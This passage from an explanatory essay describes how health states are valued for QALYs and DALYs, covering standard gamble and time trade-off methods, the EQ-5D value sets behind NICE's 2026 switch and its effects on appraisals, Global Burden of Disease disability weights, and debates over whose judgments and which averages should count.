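The scales in the glucose studies apply only to diabetes. They can't be used to compare a risk of 2 out of 4 on an error grid with a painful hip or a year of life lost to cancer. Health services have to make such comparisons because they pay for all kinds of treatment from one budget, and many of them use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to do so. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses it to advise the health service on which treatments to pay for.

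Each state of health has a value on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Someone who lives four years in a state with a value of 0.7 has 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 QALYs, the same as someone who lives 2.8 years in full health. Researchers have several ways to find out what people would trade for better health.

### Gambles, shorter lives and simple choices

In the standard gamble, an interviewer describes a state, such as constant pain that makes it hard to work, and offers a choice. The person can live in that state for certain or take a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills at once. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. Expected utility theory values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so at that point

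value of the state = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Someone who would accept a 15% risk of death, but no more, gives the state a value of 0.85.

The time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. The person chooses between ten years in the state, followed by death, and t years in full health. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a severe skin disease, interviewers moved t between high and low values until the person had no preference. The value of the state is then t/10. For example, if ten years in the state are as good as seven in full health, the value is 0.7.

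Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state, so even t = 0 is too attractive. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, describe the composite time trade-off, which deals with this by adding ten healthy years before the bad ones. The person now compares ten healthy years plus ten years in the state with t healthy years and nothing after. If v is the value of the state,

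10 + 10v = t, so v = (t − 10)/10

A person who would accept only four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones gives the state a value of −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1, from someone who would give up all the healthy years to avoid the bad ones.

In a discrete choice task, people see descriptions of two health states and say which is better, without having to find a point of indifference. Researchers infer the values of the states from how often people choose each one. In the usual model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the difference between their values. If 73% of people choose A, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This difference is not measured in years of healthy life, and it doesn't show whether either state is better than death, so researchers need other information to put the results on the QALY scale. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*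 gave 1,200 people both discrete choices and time trade-offs, then fitted one model to all the answers.

### Why one state gets several values

The methods can produce different values for the same health state even when the same person answers, because the answers also depend on the person's attitudes to risk and time.

Standard gambles usually give higher values than time trade-offs. A person may value a year in pain at 0.7 of a healthy year and still refuse a treatment with a 30% risk of immediate death. If the highest risk they accept is 10%, the gamble gives a value of 0.9, which is 0.2 higher because they fear the gamble itself.

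In a time trade-off, people give up their last years, which many care less about than earlier ones. Suppose someone values a year in pain at 0.7 of a healthy year but counts each year 5% less than the one before. That person would consider about 6.4 healthy years as good as ten years in pain, so the interviewer would record 0.64. Other people refuse to give up any time, perhaps because they want to see their children grow up, and the interviewer records a value of 1 for a state they clearly dislike.

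The formulas also assume that a year in a state has the same value however long the state lasts. Someone might tolerate severe pain for a year but find ten years of it unbearable. A question about ten years of pain would then give too low a value for a patient who recovers after six months.

Discrete choice tasks avoid some of these problems, but people can simplify them by looking at only one feature. If someone always picks the description with less pain, their choices can't be used to estimate how much mobility they would give up for less pain.

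Rating scales require no sacrifice. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, analysed a 2017 survey in which English adults rated their own health at an average of 79.2 out of 100. The same adults also described their health, and the trade-off values for those descriptions averaged 0.891. There is no reason to expect the two averages to match, since the bottom of the rating scale is the worst imaginable health rather than death, and the trade-off values came from other people. An analyst who used ratings for one treatment and trade-off values for another could easily mistake this gap for a benefit of the second treatment.

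### The EQ-5D and its value sets

Researchers usually have patients fill in a standard questionnaire instead of seeking a new valuation of each patient's condition. They then convert the answers to a weight using a value set, a table or formula that covers every possible combination of answers. NICE prefers the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

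The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels for each dimension (no problems, some problems and extreme problems), which gives 3⁵ = 243 health states. The newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels (none, slight, moderate, severe and extreme), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125. Researchers write a state as five digits, one per dimension, so 21111 on the EQ-5D-5L means slight problems with mobility and none with anything else.

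No study could ask enough people about all 3,125 states, so researchers collect values for a small selection and fit a model to them. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that the resulting value set subtracts a fixed amount from 1 for each level of each dimension. The five-level version needs 20 deductions, four for each dimension. This is a weighted sum like the Apgar score, except that going from moderate to severe pain can lower the value more than going from slight to moderate. Adding up the deductions gives a value to states that nobody in the study considered.

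These weights come mainly from the general public, which pays for the health service and may need it later, though some economists would rather ask patients. With the EQ-5D, for example, patients describe their own health and members of the public value each description. Clinicians had more influence on earlier weights. Rachel Rosser and Paul Kind's 1978 scale of disability and distress, which British economists used in some early QALY calculations, took its weights from 70 people, including doctors, nurses, patients and healthy volunteers. The first Global Burden of Disease study, in the 1990s, took its disability weights from panels of health professionals.

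### A worked example from the 1990s value set

The first British value set for the EQ-5D came from interviews in 1993, in which about 3,000 adults valued 42 states by time trade-off. Paul Dolan published the model in 1997. It makes these deductions from 1:

| Dimension | Some problems | Extreme problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
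| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

A further 0.081 is deducted for any departure from full health, and another 0.269 (the N3 term) if at least one dimension is at the extreme level.

Suppose a patient with arthritis has extreme pain, some problems with walking and usual activities, some anxiety, and no trouble with self-care. This is state 21232, and its value is

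1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.036 − 0.386 − 0.071 − 0.269 = 0.088

A treatment reduces the pain from extreme to moderate and changes nothing else. The new state, 21222, has a value of

1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.036 − 0.123 − 0.071 = 0.620

The patient gains 0.532 of a QALY each year. If the benefit lasts five years, the gain is 2.66 QALYs, before discounting later years. If the treatment costs £70,000 more than existing care, each extra QALY costs about £26,300. Economists call this figure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER. NICE compares it with a threshold, which it recently raised to between £25,000 and £35,000.

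More than half of this patient's gain comes from the N3 term. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) points out that the term applies to 211 of the 243 states, and 210 of those have values below 0.5. A treatment therefore produces a large extra gain when it moves a patient's only extreme problem to a less severe level. If another dimension stays at the extreme level, the term still applies, and the same pain relief would be worth only 0.263 a year for our patient.

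The scale also has a gap at the top, since the mildest possible problem gives a value of 0.883 and no state falls between that and 1. So curing a patient's last slight difficulty with usual activities adds 0.117 QALYs a year, even if the patient hardly notices it.

For states worse than death, the 1993 interviewers asked people to compare immediate death with ten years of life that began in the bad state and ended in full health. If someone judged four bad years followed by six healthy ones to be exactly as good as immediate death, then 4v + 6 = 0, and the state's value v was −1.5. Values could be far lower than that, so the researchers rescaled the negative ones to lie between 0 and −1, which turned −1.5 into −0.6. The rescaled number no longer expresses the trade-off that the person accepted. Cheng and colleagues list the use of different questions for states better and worse than death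 among the main criticisms of the old set. More than a third of the states in that set have negative values.

### The 2018 value set for England

The five-level questionnaire was meant to detect smaller problems, and it seems to do so. In the surveys that Cheng and colleagues used, 59.6% of English adults reported no problems on any dimension in 2014, when the questionnaire had three levels, compared with 44.6% in 2017, when it had five. The surveys questioned different people, but the two samples were similar in age, sex and employment.

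In *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), Nancy Devlin and colleagues derived values for the new form in England from 996 people's answers to composite time trade-offs and discrete choices. The worst state was valued at −0.285, compared with −0.594 in the old set, and only 5.1% of states were valued as worse than death. They warned that earlier studies might have overestimated the QALYs gained by treating people in very poor health.

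England's Department of Health and Social Care then commissioned an independent quality review, which criticised both the interviews and the modelling. Rowen and colleagues summarise the complaints from this review and later ones:

- Many time trade-off answers fell on the easy values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.
- Some people gave a higher value to a state that was plainly worse.
- Interviewers did not always follow the protocol, and few participants used the task for states worse than death.
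- The model treated answers of 1 as if the true value might be higher, although nothing is better than full health on this scale.

A person who says five years may have rounded an honest opinion, and rounding errors can largely cancel out across a thousand people. Preferring a worse health state is a more serious problem because it is harder to explain except as confusion or inattention, and it directly affects the deductions.

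Devlin and colleagues rejected the criticisms and published a defence of their methods. According to NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*, a poor value set could lead to bad decisions about public money, but a new study would be slow and expensive. Four more experts reported concerns about the data and the model. NICE decided not to use the set, noting that the English study had been one of the first of its kind and that the international protocol had since improved.

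NICE had already told companies in 2017 to keep using the 1990s values, and repeated this in 2019. If a trial had used the five-level questionnaire, analysts had to convert the answers with a statistical mapping between the two versions. This made new evidence comparable with old appraisals, but could give strange results for individual states. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues (2026), in *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, checked all 12,500 ways a patient can get one level worse on one dimension. Under the mapping that NICE later adopted, the value rose in 11.4% of them, so a treatment could score better for making a patient worse. This flaw meant the measure needed replacing, although the analysis doesn't show how often it affected an appraisal, because it counts every change equally, however rare among real patients.

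### The interviews behind the 2026 value set

Rowen and colleagues designed the replacement study, which ran from January to September 2023, to address complaints about its predecessor. They dropped the discrete choices because reviewers had objected to how the English model combined them with time trade-offs. They also raised the target to 1,200 interviews and added 16 health states to the 86 in the international protocol, for a total of 102, about 3% of all possible states. Other studies had suggested that asking about more states would improve predictions more than asking more people about the same ones.

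Each participant valued ten states, always including the worst state, 55555, and one mild state. As a result, nearly every participant valued the worst state, but only about 100 valued a typical state in between. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that 1,102 of the interviews took place by video call and 98 in person.

The interviewers began with a practice question about needing a wheelchair. The research team flagged an interview if the interviewer spent less than three minutes on that question, did not explain the task for states worse than death, or took less than five minutes over the ten real tasks. The team also flagged an interview if the participant valued the worst state at least 0.5 higher than some other state. If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the team would discard the interviewer's data and retrain them. These checks mostly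 concern the interviewer because Rowen and colleagues found no agreed way to tell an unusual preference from a careless answer.

After the ten tasks, participants saw the health states ranked by their answers, with those worse than death in a different colour. They could mark any values they wanted to reconsider, and the researchers left those values out of the model. Participants in a Delphi study can replace an answer they no longer accept, but here they could only withdraw it. Leaving out the marked values is a sensible way to remove mistakes if people are equally likely to make them in either direction. If people mostly reconsidered very low values, it would raise the average.

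The final model is a random-effects Tobit model. Each person gave ten answers, and someone who hates giving up time will give high values in all ten. The random effect accounts for this tendency, so the model doesn't treat one person's ten answers as independent.

The Tobit part adjusts for the floor at −1. Suppose three people's true values for a state are −0.4, −0.8 and −1.8. The task records the last one as −1, so the recorded average is −0.73 instead of −1. A Tobit model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower" and uses the spread of the other answers to estimate how much lower. The estimate depends on an assumption about how values below −1 are distributed, because the task can't record them.

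The sample matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Reviewers had criticised the English study because people at fewer than half of the addresses it approached took part. The new study recruited partly through social media and word of mouth, so nobody can calculate its response rate. People who answer an advertisement offering £50 for a long interview about death and disability may differ from those who don't in ways that quotas for age and sex cannot correct.

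The EuroQol Research Foundation, which licenses the questionnaire, funded the study, and both it and NICE had representatives on the steering group. However, a separate quality control team reviewed the protocol, examined the data at several points and checked that it could reproduce the model. The English study had none of these checks while it was under way.

### Higher values on a narrower scale

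| | 1990s UK set | 2018 England set | 2026 UK set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 243 | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| People interviewed | About 3,000 | 996 | 1,200 |
| States valued directly | 42 | 86 | 102 |
| Method | Time trade-off | Composite time trade-off and discrete choice | Composite time trade-off |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* by OHE, a health economics research organisation in London, anxiety or depression and usual activities have more relative weight in the 2026 set than in the 1990s one, mobility and self-care have less, and pain still has the most.

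The questionnaire, the interview and the model all changed at the same time, so we can't conclude that the British now care more about mental health than they did in 1993, although they may well do. OHE gives the same warning. To separate the causes, somebody would have to repeat the 1993 interviews with people today.

The worst states have nearly equal values in the two UK sets, but most states between them and full health have higher values in the new set. Biz and colleagues report that the average across all states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Patients are seldom in the worst states, so the effect on actual questionnaires is more informative. When Cheng and colleagues scored the same English adults with the mapping to the old values and with the new set, the averages were 0.833 and 0.891.

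This small difference has opposite effects on treatments that extend life and treatments that improve health. An extra year of life for the average adult is now worth 7% more. But the gap between the average adult and full health has shrunk from 0.167 to 0.109, so curing all of that adult's health problems now produces about a third less benefit.

The difference is larger among sick people. Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026), in *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses*, applied several countries' value sets to the same answers from patients with kidney failure in a European trial. A year of life had an average value of 0.673 with the old UK values and 0.753 with the new ones. The old UK values gave the lowest average of all the sets tested, and Romania's gave the highest, 0.807.

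The disputed English set would have given almost the same population average as its replacement, 0.885 compared with 0.891. The two sets differed more for people who described their health as very bad, whose average was 0.313 with the English set and 0.243 with the new one, mainly because the sets weight pain differently. This suggests that the long dispute mattered most for the sickest patients. The close population averages don't settle the argument over the quality of the English data, since errors on different health states can cancel out.

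NICE calls the new set a more accurate depiction of current preferences, and it has good reason to, because the interviews were recent and had better checks. But researchers cannot confirm this against hospital records of deaths, as they could with APACHE. Cheng and colleagues note that differences between value sets are not differences in accuracy against an external gold standard.

### Winners and losers in 39 NICE appraisals

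Biz and colleagues estimated how the new values would have affected 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and 2024. In the economic models behind those decisions, they converted every health value from the old set to the new one and left everything else unchanged.

Suppose a cancer drug adds two years of life in a health state valued at 0.65 under the old value set and 0.73 under the new one. Its gain rises from 1.30 to 1.46 QALYs. Suppose also that a skin treatment improves ten years of life from 0.70 to 0.85 under the old set and from 0.80 to 0.90 under the new one. Its gain falls from 1.5 to 1.0 QALYs, even though both values are higher under the new set.

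The real appraisals followed this pattern. The table gives the median changes from NICE's summary of the study:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, no longer life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer medicines became more cost-effective, and all 11 medicines that improved life without extending it became less so. Of the 11 medicines that extended the lives of people with other conditions, seven became more cost-effective. A 37% fall in QALYs raises the cost per QALY by 59% because the same cost is divided by only 63% as many QALYs.

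The losing medicines treat migraine, chronic drooling, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, hair loss from alopecia areata, and four skin diseases, including eczema and psoriasis. None treats a mental illness. OHE suggests that mental health treatments may benefit from the new weights, but this sample cannot show whether the extra weight on anxiety and depression makes up for the narrower scale.

Changes of this size can alter a decision. A migraine drug that cost £22,000 per QALY under the old values would cost about £35,000 after the median increase, moving it from below NICE's threshold range to the top of it. A cancer drug at £39,000 would fall to about £34,300, which is within the range.

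The main technical weakness is the conversion. Biz and colleagues had only average values for each stage of a disease, not data on individual patients, and many different mixtures of patients can produce the same average. However, their mapping is unusually well supported, because it comes from 50,000 people who filled in both versions of the questionnaire. The direction of the results is also more certain than the exact percentages, because it follows from the two value sets themselves.

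NICE argues that the 59% figure exaggerates the threat to patients because most of the medicines in that group produced very small QALY gains, so a small price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. Suppose a medicine adds 0.02 of a QALY and costs £500 more than existing care, or £25,000 per QALY. If the gain falls by 37%, the company has to reduce the extra cost by £185 to get back to £25,000. That is a discount of about 4% on a medicine that costs £5,000, but 31% on one that costs £600. NICE says it expects no significant harm to patients' access, but outsiders cannot check this because it relies on confidential price data.

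The drug industry is less confident. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry examined 71 appraisals and also found that the effect depends on the type of treatment. The association found a risk that patients could lose access to some medicines as well, but it has an interest in stressing this risk because it represents companies that would have to cut their prices.

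NICE also gives extra weight to severe conditions, multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. A condition can qualify based on how many QALYs patients can expect to lose to it, which also depends on the value set. When analysts checked 57 decisions, only two received a lower multiplier under the new values, so this rule doesn't offset the main effect and adds little to it.

OHE sees a tension between the new values and what people say about public spending. In a time trade-off, people think about their own lives, and the new value set built from their choices favours prolonging life. When researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many would rather improve patients' remaining time than prolong it. People can consistently hold both views, since they may want something for themselves that they don't think a health service should buy. But NICE uses the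 value set, which reflects only people's choices about their own lives, to decide how to spend public money.

### NICE's decision in August 2026

NICE consulted on the change from 15 April to 13 May 2026 and adopted the new value set on 27 August. From that date, its standard analyses for adults must use the five-level questionnaire and the 2026 UK values. Cheng and colleagues report that the interim methods statement replaces the 2019 position and overrides NICE's existing manuals. During the consultation, NICE proposed to limit any harm to particular groups by promoting the flexibility already in its methods. It did not propose a separate adjustment for treatments that only improve quality of life.

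The old three-level questionnaire will remain in use for some time, because many published trials used it. NICE proposed in its consultation to map those trials' results onto the new values, the reverse of what it had required since 2017. Mumford and colleagues warn that mixing converted and directly scored values can give the same state of health two different numbers within one analysis. The new values also cover adults only. OHE is helping to develop UK values for the children's version, which analysts have until now scored with the adult weights from the 1990s.

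## Whose judgments count, and how far they differ

The British value sets are based on the answers of ordinary adults. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease, have used doctors' judgments in some rounds and the public's in others, so their results show what can change when different people do the judging.

The study measures health loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Analysts multiply the years people live with a condition by its disability weight, then add the years lost to early death. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death, the reverse of the QALY scale. Someone who lives 20 years with a condition weighted 0.3 loses six healthy years.

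### Ten experts and the person trade-off

The disability weights published in 1996 came from a panel of ten medical experts, who covered 483 conditions, according to *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014). Üstün, Rehm and colleagues (1999) explain that the organisers chose health professionals for their familiarity with many conditions and their outcomes.

The panel used the person trade-off, in which members judge how many people helped in one way are worth as much as a given number helped in another. Suppose a member judges that prolonging the lives of 2,500 blind people by a year is worth as much as doing the same for 1,000 healthy people. A year of life without sight then has a value of 1,000/2,500 = 0.4, and blindness has a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

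Another version of the question compared giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life with curing a number of blind people for a year. Someone who gives blindness a weight of 0.6 should consider about 1,667 cures equal to the 1,000 extra years, because 1,000/1,667 = 0.6. Panel members whose two answers implied different weights had to reconsider their answers until the weights matched. The panel valued only a few conditions this way and then placed the others on a scale between them.

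Critics objected to the forced match. A person can coherently believe that blind and sighted people have an equal claim to have their lives saved, which implies a weight of 0 for blindness, and that restoring sight is worth a great deal, which implies a much higher weight. The protocol treated holding both views as a mistake to correct.

### Thirty thousand people and a simpler question

For the 2010 round, Salomon, Vos and colleagues replaced the experts with the public (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. Respondents read short descriptions of two people, such as one who is blind and one with constant neck pain, and said which was healthier. Many people with no schooling were able to answer these questions.

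The researchers then inferred the severity of each condition from how often people chose it, as in the discrete choice tasks used for QALYs. They used a probit model:

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(a − b)

Here a and b are the positions of the two conditions on a scale of health, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The conditions are equally severe if 50% of respondents choose A, half a unit apart if 69% do, and one unit apart if 84% do.

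These units don't show how a condition compares with death, so some of the web respondents also compared health programmes. If preventing 1,000 deaths is worth as much as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, the condition has a weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. This is also a person trade-off, but respondents compare preventing illness with preventing death rather than choosing whose life to prolong.

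The public surveys therefore determined the order of the conditions, but how bad they are compared with death came from a much narrower group of web respondents, of whom 93% had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. So many of them seemed to answer the programme questions at random that the researchers discarded the answers to those questions and kept the 2010 link to death. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, part of the 2021 round, still took its weights from these surveys.

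Individual answers to the paired comparisons were noisy too. When 7,810 respondents saw the same pair at the start and end of the questionnaire, 71% gave the same answer both times; random answers would match 50% of the time. With hundreds of thousands of answers, the averages can still be stable.

### Why blindness, deafness and paraplegia changed

Across the 126 conditions that could be matched, the correlation between the old weights and those of 2010 was 0.70. Some weights changed drastically:

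| Condition | Older weight | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Complete deafness | Up to 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Paraplegia, treated | 0.725 | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Heroin dependence (moderate to severe in 2013) | 0.25 (all illicit drugs) | 0.641 | 0.697 |

Changes in how deafness and paraplegia were described greatly changed their weights. The 2010 description of deafness left out its social effects, and the weight rose more than sixfold when the researchers added difficulty in communicating and relating to other people. They also added incontinence to the description of paraplegia. The same twenty years with treated paraplegia counted as a loss of 0.9 healthy years under the 2010 weight and 5.9 under the 2013 weight.

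New respondents can't explain much of this. For the conditions common to both rounds, the overall correlation between the 2010 and 2013 weights was 0.992, even though Europeans made up half the 2013 sample. Salomon and colleagues conclude that adding a symptom or altering a description matters more than differences between countries.

The description of heroin dependence had the opposite problem. Most other descriptions gave only symptoms and limitations, but this one named the drug, so respondents may have been marking down people they disapproved of.

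Blindness is harder to explain. In *Does blindness count?*, Braithwaite, Taylor and three other eye specialists mainly blame the switch from asking about disability to asking who is healthier. They report that blind people often say they aren't sick but just can't see. The 2010 survey did define health in terms of physical and mental limitations, but only once, before a long series of comparisons. Four of the five specialists were also among the many co-authors of the 2012 study.

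The earlier studies they list support their view. Dutch and Estonian medical experts rating disability gave blindness weights of 0.43 and 0.48. A panel of 39 lay people and 17 health workers in Burkina Faso, also rating disability, gave it 0.36. All the surveys that asked about health produced weights below 0.2. The Burkina Faso figure suggests that replacing experts with lay people accounts for only part of the fall in the weight, although that panel was small and used a different method.

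The choice of weight can greatly change the estimated benefit of a treatment. In one analysis of cataract surgery that Braithwaite and colleagues cite, the estimate fell from 2,599 DALYs to 156 when the analysts replaced the old weight for blindness with the 2010 weight for moderate loss of vision. The World Health Organization declined to adopt the new weight for blindness and proposed 0.338 instead.

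### Patients, clinicians and the public

Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than other people imagine. In *Whose quality of life?* (2003), Peter Ubel and two colleagues give the example of life on kidney dialysis, which the public rated at 0.39 on the QALY scale and patients rated at 0.56.

Part of the gap between patients' and healthy people's judgments may come from adaptation. Patients learn new skills, change their plans and find other things to enjoy, while healthy people imagine mainly what they would lose. Patients may also come to mean something different by "good health". However, Haagsma and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed the gap, and a 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference overall.

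Clinicians can also misjudge how patients feel about their lives. In a 1994 American study by Gerhart and colleagues, 18% of emergency care staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had survived such an injury were glad. The survivors who answered may have been doing better than those who did not, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 74 percentage points.

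Comparisons of clinicians with the public give mixed results. In a Zimbabwean study of 22 conditions, the correlation between the two groups' rankings was only 0.32, but with so few conditions the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.65. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* reports that professionals in Burkina Faso rated seven of nine conditions as less severe than lay people did. Professionals gave diabetes a lower weight than lay people did (0.34 compared with 0.49), but they gave paraplegia a higher one (0.55 compared with 0.42). So no single correction would turn clinicians' weights into the public's.

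Üstün and colleagues asked 241 health professionals, policymakers, people with disabilities and carers in 14 countries to rank 17 conditions. The groups agreed substantially, with an average correlation of 0.76 between their rankings. But rankings can't show differences like the one over dialysis, because two groups can rank every condition identically and still disagree about how much life they would give up to avoid any of them.

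### Agreement between countries

Answers to the 2010 surveys agreed more across countries than many critics had expected. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75 and the answers were noisier. The correlation between the highly educated web respondents and the sample from Tanzania, where schooling was lowest, was 0.89.

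Two sets of weights can correlate highly and still differ greatly in size. If one country's weights were exactly double another's, the correlation would be 1. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used almost the same method with 37,318 people in Japan. Its weights also correlated highly with the global ones, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two.

The household surveys also left out the questions comparing illness with death. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not tell whether people in different countries make the same trade-off between the two. There is some reason to doubt it, because when Schwarzinger (2003) obtained weights for 15 disease stages from panels in five western European countries, the panels agreed less using the person trade-off than using other methods.

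Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that QALY weights usually come from each country's population, while disability weights are universal. *Measuring health in a vacuum* objects that universal weights count blindness the same in Niger as in the United Kingdom, whatever help blind people can get in each country. But *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, from the 2015 round, argues that a worldwide comparison needs one standard, and that analyses of a single country could use local weights. This division is sensible, since local weights could make a disease look less serious in one country only because people there had grown used to it.

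### Who should set the weights

Only patients know what a condition is like to live with, and the spinal injury study shows how wrong others can be about this. But a patient usually knows only one serious condition, and setting a weight means comparing it with others. Adaptation also creates a moral problem. If people become content by giving up things they once valued, their ratings may hide a loss that a health service ought to prevent.

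Clinicians have seen many conditions and can compare them. They are trained to know how a disease progresses, but this gives them no special authority on how much hearing is worth compared with the use of one's legs. They also see patients mostly when something is wrong. Salomon and colleagues add that, when judging a condition, clinicians may unwittingly include the other illnesses that usually accompany it.

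The argument for using the public's judgments is political. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* argues that weights that guide the allocation of public resources should reflect the views of the population. NICE likewise requires valuation studies to reflect the general population, and it replaced the 1990s values partly because the population had changed. The evidence on wording weakens this argument, because the public's judgments carry less democratic authority if respondents rate deafness from a description that leaves out isolation.

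Giving the groups different jobs partly solves that last problem. Patients can describe how a condition affects them, and the public can decide how much those effects matter, as with the EQ-5D. This would not have settled the dispute over blindness, where people disagreed about what they were supposed to be rating.

### The disability-rights objection

Disability-rights advocates object to QALYs no matter who supplies the values. If a year on dialysis is worth 0.39, a treatment that keeps a dialysis patient alive for ten more years produces 3.9 QALYs, while one that gives someone ten more years in full health produces 10. If both treatments cost the same, each QALY costs more than twice as much for the dialysis patient, and a strict limit on the cost per QALY could exclude that patient's treatment.

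This argument has influenced law more in the United States than in Britain. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. Oregon had used a telephone survey in which residents rated states of health, and federal officials considered this incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the ratings and won approval the following year.

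The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. When Congress let Medicare negotiate drug prices in 2022, it also barred the use of evidence that treats extending a disabled person's life as less valuable. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against using such measures to deny disabled people equal access to care in programmes it funds.

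Defenders of QALYs reply that giving life with a disability a low value also helps disabled people, because it raises the measured benefit of treating the disability. Restoring a dialysis patient to full health for a year gains 0.61 QALYs by the public's value but only 0.44 by the patients' own. Using the patients' values instead would raise the measured benefit of keeping these patients alive and lower the measured benefit of curing them. Defenders also point out that agencies usually assess a treatment for everyone who might receive it, so a patient's unrelated disability doesn't affect the decision. That argument doesn't apply when the treatment is for the disabling condition itself.

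The reply about cures is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. It shows that one number is being used for two purposes, as in the 1996 person trade-off. People who think that all lives have an equal claim to be saved, and that disabilities are worth treating, need a separate number for each judgment.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit, reports the QALY alongside a measure that gives every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's health. The drawback is that a drug that adds two years of severe pain gets the same credit for those years as one that adds two comfortable years. Turner and colleagues describe other adjustments that keep the QALY but give more weight to gains for people who are severely ill or otherwise worse off.

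### Averages of a divided panel

After choosing whom to ask, researchers still have to combine differing answers. Panel members who agree on the facts can disagree about values, as physicians do about ethical dilemmas.

Suppose treatment A leaves patients dependent on a ventilator at home but otherwise comfortable, and treatment B leaves them in moderate pain. Ten people rate both outcomes on the QALY scale. Four rate A at 0.1 because they find dependence on a machine almost unbearable, and the other six rate it at 0.9. Five rate B at 0.5, and the other five rate it at 0.7.

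| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| 20th percentile (here, the second-lowest rating) | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

Everyone's rating of B is within 0.1 of B's mean, but everyone's rating of A is at least 0.32 away from A's mean, which is a moderate rating that nobody on the panel gave. If one of the four opponents of A changed their rating to 0.9, A's mean would rise to 0.66. A would then score higher than B on both the mean and the median, but still lower on the 20th percentile.

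The median has the opposite weakness. It doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels, and it can jump when a few members of a closely divided panel change their ratings. If two of the six supporters switched to 0.1, the median for A would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, while the mean would fall only to 0.42.

Health economists nearly always use the mean. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, call it indefensible to treat the mean as the only reasonable choice. Manski sat on the steering group for the new UK value set, and Mullahy sat on its quality control team. They propose that planners consider quantiles, such as the median or the 20th percentile. Using a low quantile expresses more concern about inequality, because planners then judge a policy by the welfare of people who fare badly under it or, at the extreme, of only the worst-off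 person.

Quantiles are also less sensitive to limits on what the interview can record. The UK time trade-off had a floor of −1, so researchers needed a Tobit model to estimate the mean. The median is the same with or without that floor, as long as more than half of the true values lie above it.

The practical drawback of quantiles, such as medians, is that they can't be summed the way means can. Suppose three people value three health states, and each person gives a different state a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. The median for every state is 0, but if each person spends a year in each state, each person's total is 1, so the median total is also 1. An analyst can find the mean total by adding the means in a table, but to find the median total, the analyst needs to know which values came from the same person.

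Paired comparisons hide disagreement more thoroughly than a mean does. If half of the respondents are certain that A is healthier and the other half are certain that B is, the probit model puts A and B at the same point on the scale, just as it would if everyone thought the two were equally healthy and guessed.

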